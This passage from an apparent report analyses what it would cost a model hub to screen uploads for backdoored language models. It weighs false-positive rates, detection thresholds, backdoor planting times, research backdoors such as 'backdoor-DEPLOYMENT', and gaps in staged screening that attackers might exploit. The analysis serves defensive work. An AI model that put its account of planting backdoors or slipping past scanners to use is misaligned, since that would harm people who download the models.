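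The first row uses the repository count from Düzgün's November 2026 scan. The figure of 4,000 daily uploads is an estimate. Siddiq and colleagues put the hub at about 2.1 million models in January, so it grew by roughly 3,700 a day over the year, and 4,000 allows for some deletions. Scanning 4,000 models a day would cost $4.4 million to $26 million a year and keep 167 to 1,000 processors running continuously.

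These budgets also assume that every upload resembles the models in Yan and colleagues' tests and fits on one H100. Many repositories contain adapters or small models, which should be cheaper to scan. Others contain models too large for a standard H100, which has 80 GB of memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. The hourly price affects the total cost less than the running time does. Scanning every repository for one hour would cost $7.7 million at $2.35 an hour and $19.5 million at $5.97.

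Planting a backdoor can take much less time than scanning for one. Tanveer put a backdoor into Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, in 332 seconds, less than a tenth of CodeScan's average running time. The payload was only the word "PWNED", so a more useful backdoor might take longer. Even without a working backdoor, an attacker could run up a hub's bill by uploading junk models. Scanning 10,000 of them would cost at least $30,000, so a hub that scans every upload would have to limit how many scans each account can trigger.

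### Reading is cheaper than running

A hub can compare hashes or subtract weights without running the uploaded model. Faisal's report on Düzgün's scan says that 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights. This is a secondhand figure, but it gives a sense of scale. At 10 gigabytes a second, reading all of it would take:

2.56 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ 10¹⁰ bytes per second = 256,000 seconds

That is about three days. Running all those models for an hour each in the same three days would take about 3,200 processors.

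GGUF repositories are only 7% of the hub. If the other repositories were as large on average, reading everything would take 43 days, but the hub would have to do it only once. Reading a day's 4,000 new uploads would take about 75 minutes. Subtracting the base model adds some arithmetic and a second set of weights to read, but is still far less work than generating thousands of answers.

### Most flags could be false

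If one model in 100,000 contained behavioral tampering, the hub would have about 33 tampered models. A scanner that detected 88% of them, close to the rate of Microsoft's scanner on fixed-answer backdoors, would catch 29. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise about 32,700 false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is:

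πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of models that are tampered with, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When tampering is rare, f matters far more than d. In this example, perfect detection would catch only four more tampered models, and the 32,700 false alarms would remain.

Nobody knows the true value of π, and Düzgün's scan of file structure can't supply it. With the same scanner, the results for three possible values are:

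| Share tampered with | Tampered models | True flags | False flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 33 | 29 | 32,700 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,273 | 2,881 | 32,700 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 32,734 | 28,806 | 32,400 | 47% |

A 1% false-positive rate would be tolerable if tampering affected one model in a hundred, but it would overwhelm reviewers if tampering affected one in 100,000. At the lower rate, a scanner checking 4,000 uploads a day would flag about 40 clean models daily and catch a tampered one about once every four weeks. If each review took half an hour, the hub would need 20 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers would check more than 1,100 clean models before reaching a tampered one, and they might well stop paying attention before then.

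The hub could require two different scanners to agree before it raised an alarm. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, both would flag only one clean model in 10,000. The hub would then raise 327 false alarms and catch 25 of the 33 tampered models. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a clean model with unusual training may trigger both scanners.

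### Proving that false alarms are rare

If one model in 100,000 is tampered with, a scanner needs a false-positive rate of about 0.0009% for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming that rate would require running the scanner on a very large number of clean models.

A tester who sees no false alarms among n clean models can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, the same formula used to size spot checks. Showing that the rate is below 0.0009% would take about 340,000 clean models with no false alarms.

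Published tests cover far fewer models than a hub hosts. Microsoft's test included only 13 clean models. *EntropyScan* raised no false alarms on 96 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. On a hub of this size, that rate would mean roughly 100,000 false alarms.

Yan and colleagues found an average false-positive rate of 7.4% for CodeScan, equivalent to two of 27 clean models, and 70.4% for BAIT, or 19 of 27. Ordinary code is often repetitive enough to mislead BAIT. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months whatever the prompt. When Yan and colleagues added CodeScan's vulnerability check to BAIT, it raised no false alarms but caught only 17% to 30% of the tampered models, depending on the flaw.

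The time limit also affects these rates. Each additional token is another chance to mistake normal code for a payload, and Yan and colleagues note that stopping after six hours hides false alarms that BAIT would have raised later. A hub that paid for longer scans might therefore get more false alarms.

Raising the threshold for flagging a model reduces false alarms, but raising it much may let backdoored models through. Khilar set the threshold for weight differences at the highest score of any held-out clean model. On SmolLM2, every backdoored model scored at least 2.2 times the threshold. On Qwen2.5, the lowest-scoring backdoored model reached only 1.34 times the threshold, which was based on a single clean model. Including one unusual but honest fine-tune could have raised the threshold above the scores of some backdoored models.

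Thresholds for changes in ordinary behavior have an even worse problem. Tanveer trained GPT-2 twice with the same settings but different random seeds, and the two models' predictions on eight prompts differed about 3,770 times as much as those of the clean and backdoored versions of Phi-2. Tanveer cautions that the ratio doesn't measure normal variation in Phi-2, because GPT-2 is a different model. But a threshold low enough to catch that backdoor would probably flag nearly every honest fine-tune.

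Training clean test models from scratch would also be expensive. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,800 GPU-hours to train their 117 models, or about 24 GPU-hours each. At $3 per GPU-hour, each model would cost about $72, so 340,000 would cost more than $24 million, not including scanning.

A hub could get a rough answer more cheaply by running the scanner on a random sample of existing uploads without acting on the results. If tampering is rare, nearly all the flags will be false, so the share of models flagged will be close to the false-positive rate. A trial on 10,000 models would cost between $30,000 and $180,000. It couldn't establish a rate as low as 0.0009%, but it would easily show whether the rate was nearer 0.1% or 7%, enough to rule out many scanners. It would also include the wide variety of training settings that research test sets lack.

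### What file scanners have shown

Hubs already get false alarms from file scanners. JFrog (2025) analyzed the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and claimed that more than 96% of the flags were false. JFrog published this figure to promote its own scanner, and no independent reviewer appears to have checked it. The same announcement separately claims that JFrog's scanner eliminates 96% of the existing false positives.

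JFrog gives examples of false alarms. Many scanners treat `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of a program by name, as dangerous. Attackers can use it to reach system commands, but an ordinary image-recognition model may use it to find its own processing function. The scanners also flagged a harmless test model named "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP".

JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. Many of these warnings came from Lambda layers, which let a TensorFlow model include Python code. According to JFrog, the scanners flagged any model with such a layer, whatever the code did, and users learned to ignore the label. A model whose hidden code opened the Windows calculator got the same label. Opening the calculator is harmless, but it proved that the model could run system commands.

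If JFrog's figure is right, at most one "unsafe" flag in 25 was correct, which is still far better than one in 1,100. A reviewer can also settle most disputes about a file by reading the code, but a suspicious pattern in the weights may have no explanation that a person can check. Tanveer's scanner called all 17 clean models SUSPICIOUS, which shows how a label can become meaningless.

### What a false flag does to a publisher

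A false warning can drive users away from a publisher, including users outside the hub. JFrog sells a proxy that blocks high-risk models before they enter a customer's network. If companies connected such tools to a hub's behavioral warnings, one false warning could cut a publisher off from all those companies at once, and the publisher might never learn why downloads had fallen.

Publishers can often fix a file warning by removing the suspicious import or converting the file to safetensors, but they have no similar fix for a warning about the weights. Khilar's method originally flagged two clean models that were unusual only in their low learning rate. Their publisher would have had no reason to suspect the learning rate, and retraining a model could change its behavior or cost more than a volunteer can afford. A hub that flags a model should therefore give the publisher the evidence and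 a way to appeal. A trigger phrase with sample answers would be much easier to dispute than a score.

A false alarm about a base model would do more damage, because thousands of fine-tunes may depend on it. The hub would have to decide whether to warn users of those fine-tunes too, before anyone had confirmed the result.

### Backdoors with a legitimate purpose

Some flags would be technically correct but wouldn't reveal behavioral tampering. An ownership fingerprint, for example, works like a backdoor but has a harmless payload.

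A hub could let publishers privately register a fingerprint's secret phrase and reply. If a scanner later found the phrase, a reviewer could check that it produced only the registered reply. The hub would need to test variations of the phrase, since a dishonest publisher could register a harmless reply and hide a harmful one behind a similar phrase. It would also have to keep the registered phrases secure, because anyone who stole them could train the fingerprints out of other people's models.

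Researchers also publish backdoored models openly. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, and both had "backdoor-DEPLOYMENT" in their names, which disclosed the backdoor and most of the trigger. Blocking them would not have protected anyone who had read the name, and it would have made the scanner harder to test. Labeling such models clearly is better than blocking them. But someone could republish the same weights under a name that doesn't mention the backdoor, so the hub should keep the hashes of known research backdoors and check new uploads against them. It could also compare weights to look for altered copies.

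Models with their refusals removed are harder to classify. Removing refusals is tampering if the publisher presents the model as an ordinary customer-service assistant, but not if the model card discloses the change. The weights are the same in both cases, so the hub has to compare the scanner's findings with the publisher's description.

### Choosing a response

A hub can respond to a flag in several ways, and each has different costs:

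| Response | If the flag is false | If the flag is true |
|---|---|---|
| Private review | The publisher loses little | People keep downloading the model during the review |
| Public label | The publisher loses users, and repeated mistakes teach people to ignore labels | Users get a warning but can still download the model |
| Quarantine | An honest release is late, or an existing model stops working for its users | New downloads stop during the review |
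| Block | The publisher loses the model's place on the hub | Downloads stop, but existing copies remain |

When a flag is correct, delay can let a malicious model keep spreading. An independent check cited by Faisal found that downloads of the five malicious repositories had risen from 2,428 to 2,807 within a day of Düzgün's public report.

Quarantining a new upload does much less harm than quarantining an established model. Nobody depends on a model that appeared an hour ago, so a short delay may be acceptable. Quarantining a model with three million downloads a month would disrupt about 100,000 downloads a day, some of them by companies whose software can't start without the model. When an established model is updated, the hub could quarantine only the new version and keep offering the last one that passed screening.

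A hub's response should depend on the strength of the evidence. If a publisher claims to have copied a model unchanged and the hashes don't match, the hub can immediately label the upload as different from the original. That label is accurate even if the change is harmless. A statistical score alone justifies only a private review or a more thorough scan, because at a 1% false-positive rate, automatic blocking would remove about 40 honest uploads every day. Blocking should require evidence a reviewer can reproduce, such as a phrase that makes the model output a malicious command.

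### Screening in stages

A hub could run cheap behavioral checks on every upload and reserve expensive ones for the models that reach the most people. Microsoft already selects models by prominence for malware scanning, which it offers for "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

The hub can first use hashes to check claimed copies against their originals and every upload against a list of known tampered models. This costs almost nothing, and it should raise few false alarms as long as the hub handles format conversions separately.

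For fine-tunes and adapters with a known base, the hub can then examine how the weights differ from the base model's. Most of the cost is in preparation. Khilar's method needs about six clean fine-tunes per base model. At 24 GPU-hours per fine-tune, preparing 1,000 base models would cost about $432,000. This estimate is uncertain because Khilar tested only small models, while Yan and colleagues' training times come mostly from models with 7 billion weights.

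A flag at this stage should lead to an expensive scan but no public warning, so that false alarms use the hub's computing time without harming the publisher. If weight comparison flagged 1% of the day's 4,000 uploads, scanning those 40 models would cost $120 to $720 a day, compared with $12,000 to $72,000 for scanning all of them. However, a model whose backdoor the weight comparison missed would never get the expensive scan.

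Popular models should get the expensive scan regardless of their weight differences. Downloads are so concentrated that 10,000 models could account for most of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, scanning those models would raise about 100 false alarms in the first round, few enough for experts to spend a day on each. If only one model in 100,000 were tampered with, the hub would probably find nothing, since the expected number of tampered models among the 10,000 is 0.1. The reason to scan them anyway is that a single backdoor in a popular model could reach many people.

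Selecting models by popularity also delays the scan, because a model has to collect downloads before it qualifies. The hub could scan a model as soon as it enters the trending list, which might catch a tampered model promoted the way the fake OpenAI repository was. That wouldn't have helped with the repositories in Düzgün's scan, which averaged fewer than 500 downloads each. Scanning a random sample of the remaining uploads would at least keep attackers from being sure they could avoid the expensive scan, and it would keep the hub's estimate of the false-positive rate up to date.

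The hub has to screen each new version of a model, but it can limit the work by checking what changed. An edit to the model card needs no scan, a new chat template needs only a file check, and new weights need the full sequence. If each of the 10,000 popular models changed its weights once a month, probably an overestimate, the hub would run 120,000 scans a year.

With these assumptions, a random sample of 40 uploads a day, and $3 per GPU-hour, the first year would cost:

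| Item | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tunes for 1,000 base models | 6,000 | $432,000 |
| First scan of the 10,000 most downloaded models | 10,000 | $30,000 to $180,000 |
| New scans when their weights change | 120,000 | $360,000 to $2.2 million |
| Scans after a flag from weight comparison | 14,600 | $44,000 to $263,000 |
| Random sample of other uploads | 14,600 | $44,000 to $263,000 |
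| Total | | $0.9 million to $3.3 million |

The total leaves out staff, storage and the cost of reading the files. Scanning every existing repository once and every new upload for a year would cost between $14 million and $85 million on the same assumptions.
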